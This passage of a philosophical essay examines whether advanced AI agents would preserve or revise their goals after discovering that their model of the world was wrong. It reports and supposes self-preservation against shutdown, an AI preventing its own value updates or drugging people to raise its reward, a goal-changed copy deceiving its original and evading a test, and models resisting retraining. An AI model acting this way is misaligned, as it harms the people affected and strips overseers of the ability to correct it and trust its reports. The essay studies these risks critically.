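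*Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2019) examines Tegmark's argument and three others, on self-reference, the possibility of objective moral truths and the disorder of human motivation. Häggström finds all four far from conclusive, but still recommends caution about predictions from the framework, which he regards as the only one available. That seems a fair verdict on Tegmark, who shows that discoveries can disrupt a goal but not that they usually will.

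Gillis goes further in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, claiming that any AI capable of pioneering science would have to be open to changes in its values. A machine rigid enough to want only paper clips for ever could not, on this view, make the discoveries that would make it unstoppable. But the agent in the corridor still has a use for its old goal after revising its model. Gillis needs to explain why an agent able to rethink the world must also be willing to rethink its aims, and the example of the physics students suggests that it need not be.

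Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that an AI may gain by altering its utility function if other agents can partly observe that function and treat the AI accordingly. Several AIs in fierce competition might even end up with nearly the same function. Such an agent changes its goal because its present goal recommends the change, not because it has discovered that the goal was confused. The same is true in the earlier case of owners who would switch a machine off unless it acquired a new goal.

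### Whether an agent would judge its own goal

Totschnig rejects the argument for goal preservation, which he calls the finality argument, for two reasons. The first is that what a goal means to an agent depends on how the agent understands the world. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI with the goal of making paper clips turns the whole universe into them. Totschnig borrows a question from the philosopher Steve Petersen, who asks whether an object still counts as a paper clip if there is no paper left to clip and nobody to clip it. If the AI decides that it doesn't, the AI will stop long before it has used up the universe.

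Similar questions arise for people who inherit somebody else's instructions. A man commissioned to pursue a goal about the aether would have to read it either as its authors understood it or as they would have understood it if they had known modern physics. He can do nothing on the first reading, because the aether does not exist, and he has to guess what they wanted on the second. Lawyers disagree similarly about how to read old constitutions.

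Defenders of the finality argument can say that the goal remains the same in name while the agent learns what it means. Totschnig replies that this makes no practical difference, since nobody can predict how an agent with a very strange view of the world would interpret its instructions. This unpredictability is a good reason to worry about the instructions, but it does not show that the agent would approve of dropping them.

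His second, more ambitious objection is that an agent with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only because it serves some value, so it would pursue only goals that seemed valid to it. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from objective facts, reason, evolution or the will, but Totschnig thinks that on any of these accounts an advanced agent would probably replace its original goal. If so, people need not fear the paper clip AI, but they also cannot hope to control an advanced AI by choosing its goal wisely.

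Understanding a rule doesn't require accepting it, though. An anthropologist can fully understand a taboo and the reasons people give for it, and still eat the forbidden food. Similarly, an AI could know that people expect goals to have a justification without caring whether its own goal has one. Totschnig also says the agent would judge its goal by the values it recognises. If it already cares about those values, they seem to be its real final goals, and the finality argument applies to them. If it doesn't, it is unclear why recognising them would change what it does.

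The Ethics Blog (2022) suggests that Totschnig may still be projecting human self-images onto AI. He accuses his opponents of modelling future AI on present machines, and then imagines one that reconsiders its life as a thoughtful person might. An objectivist about value could defend him by arguing that if there are facts about what is worth pursuing, and understanding them is enough to motivate any agent, then an advanced AI would change its goal for the better. Both conditions are controversial, and the second is especially hard to believe of a machine built to do something else.

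In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), a computer scientist's reply to Totschnig, Dennis rejects the finality argument for a more practical reason. A perfect model of the world would have to be as complicated as the world itself, so every agent's model is imperfect. An agent that would never knowingly change its utility function might therefore do so by mistake. Many practical systems also don't calculate the best possible action, because they lack the time or prefer a safe option to a risky one. Some have goals they can finish, such as making enough paper clips. Dennis thinks agents like these could even change their goals deliberately.

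She also questions whether an agent needs to change its final goal to be autonomous. An AI with the fixed goal of serving humanity might make paper clips for a while, notice that there were enough, and turn to something else. Most people would call that autonomous, even though its final goal never changed. Her argument about mistakes is convincing, but it describes a change that happens to an agent, as a head injury might happen to a person. It leaves open whether the agent could have approved of the change beforehand.

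### What an agent could do before it learns more

Suppose that the soul-saving AI can act now or study the brain first, and that it thinks souls are as likely to exist as not. If they exist, church work is worth 10 and hospital work is worth 0. If they don't, its utility function gives 0 to everything. Church work then has an expected value of 5 if the AI acts now. Studying first also has an expected value of 5, because the only discovery that could change its plans is that souls don't exist, and in that case no action is worth anything. If research would lower that expected value even slightly, the AI should not do any.

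De Blanc suggests that programmers write a utility function for one model and have a procedure translate it into all the others before they switch the agent on. Suppose that they tell the AI to count a person's memories and character as the soul if there turns out to be no other kind. In a world without immortal souls, church work might then be worth 2 and hospital work, which preserves people's minds, might be worth 8. So:

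Value of acting now (church) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6

Value of acting now (hospital) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4

Value of learning first = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9

With the translation settled in advance, the AI should do the research, because the discovery only gives it information and Good's theorem applies. Someone who thinks present values should decide would recommend this, because the AI would judge everything by the function it started with. So would someone who treats transformation as ordinary uncertainty, because an AI that doesn't know which translation is right can give each one a credence, as Dana did with her possible utility functions.

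The problem of awareness growth arises again here, because the procedure can explicitly cover only models that somebody has thought of. It can include a rule for unexpected models, like de Blanc's method for matching them to old ones, but a rule that works for corridors may give absurd results for a model that nobody imagined when they wrote it.

Someone who trusts later, better-informed values would tell the AI to learn as much as it can and rely on its later judgment. This is good advice if there is a fact about what "soul" should mean once immortal souls are ruled out. If there isn't, learning more about brains won't help the AI work out how to translate its goal.

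Pettigrew's averaging faces an unusual difficulty here, because the earlier AI has no utilities for the states of the new model until somebody translates its old ones. But an agent could average several translations. In the corridor, the right end was worth 3 on one reading and 4 on the other, so its average is 3.5. The second place is worth 1 on both readings, so three steps would gain the agent 2.5 and lose it 2.1, and it should go to the right end. This compromise is sensible only if the two readings deserve equal weight.

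Chang would say that if the translations are on a par, the agent may commit itself to one. Its old utility function could not rule this out, since that function does not distinguish between the translations. Callard's aspirant is more like an AI that regards its instructions as an imperfect statement of something it is trying to understand. Such an AI would not be upset to learn that the instructions were confused, but it would need something other than its instructions to tell when its understanding had improved.

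In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) argues that no set of rules can describe human values adequately and that AI systems should learn them statistically. One danger is that an AI scoring the future by what people will want at that time can raise the score by changing what they want. Hibbard therefore proposes a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another. For example, people who are not under the influence of a drug could judge a future in which everybody takes it.

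But people's values may also improve, and Hibbard discusses systems that adapt to the values of an evolving humanity. Such a system could update its utility function on a schedule. For example, an AI might learn people's values every January and judge that year's outcomes by them. The AI could give everyone a drug that makes them passive and content. Suppose undrugged people value an ordinary year at 6 and a drugged year at 2, while drugged people value a drugged year at 9.

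| How the AI scores three years | No drug | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| By the values it learned in the first January | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| By the values it learns each January | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 2 + 9 + 9 = 20 |

An AI that used the updated scores would give people the drug, and the schedule would only delay its reward by a year. An AI that judged the whole future by the first January's values would not give people the drug, but, like any agent whose learning replaces its utility function, it would have reason to prevent the next update. Designers could try to give it the fixed goal of serving whatever values people reach through learning rather than manipulation. It would then have to distinguish learning from manipulation, which is as hard for an AI as it was for the student deciding whether to attend the seminar.

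### How far the comparison with people holds

Paul's main argument concerns what it is like to live through something. An artificial agent may have no experiences, in which case discovering that souls do not exist would feel like nothing to it. Unlike Mary or someone who has never tasted durian, it would face a difficulty closer to that of the man who wanted to live among "his people" and found that they were several groups. Studying ontological crises should therefore help us understand Dana's changing preferences and her incomplete list of outcomes, but help very little with her ignorance of what motherhood feels like.

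Unlike Dana, an AI could also copy itself, let the copy make the discovery and compare the copy's choices with its own. This makes Paul's imaginary duplicate of Dana a practical possibility. The AI could give its copy a long list of familiar choices, without learning what the copy had discovered. If the copy would disagree about 1 per cent of such choices, the probability that it would agree on 300 chosen at random is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So agreement on all 300 would be good evidence that the discovery had left the goal almost unchanged in familiar cases. It would be much weaker evidence about unfamiliar cases, where translations of the goal differ.

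A copy whose goals had changed might also give misleading answers, because persuading the original to adopt its new goals would probably help achieve them. The original could guard against this by secretly watching how the copy behaved, though a capable copy might guess that it was being tested.

Many copies would be more useful than one. A fully informed Dana might value motherhood differently depending on whether she had lived as a mother first or last, and nobody can test this on a person. An AI could give the same facts to a thousand copies in a thousand different orders. If all the copies reached the same reading of the goal, that would be some evidence that the reading came from the facts rather than from their order, though the copies might still share a mistake caused by their common design. If they reached different readings, the original would learn that the facts alone do not settle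 the question, and it would still have to choose.

Today's language models provide only limited evidence about how discoveries might unsettle an artificial agent's goals, because developers usually release them with their weights (the numbers learned in training) fixed. Such a model may discuss whether its goals make sense, but a conversation that unsettles them doesn't change its weights. If developers let models keep learning after release, a model could come to interpret its instructions differently after its developers had finished testing it.

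Training also shapes what a model says about its values. The AI company Anthropic has trained models to criticise their own answers according to written principles and then revise them. If such a model says it would welcome later corrections to its values, that may reflect a settled disposition or only a habit of giving approved answers. Suppose a model that would accept correction says so 99 per cent of the time, and one that would resist says the same 90 per cent of the time because its training rewarded that answer. A developer who thought the two equally likely should be only about 52 per cent confident, after hearing the answer, that the model would accept correction. In experiments, some language models have resisted retraining that would change their values.

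A language model's idea of itself may also be unsettled. A person usually has one body and one continuous life, so she knows whose values she would be preserving. A language model may be holding thousands of conversations at once, and its developers may replace it with a successor that has the same name. *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology* (Kulveit, 2025) argues that AI systems need not identify with a single instance or fear its ending as people fear death, but may come to do so because people are shaping them in their own image. If a model aimed to preserve its own values, what it tried to preserve would depend on whether it took "its own" to mean those of one conversation, one set of weights or a character that several models share. A model that learned more about how it works might have to reinterpret that goal before it could tell whether a proposed change conflicted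 with it.
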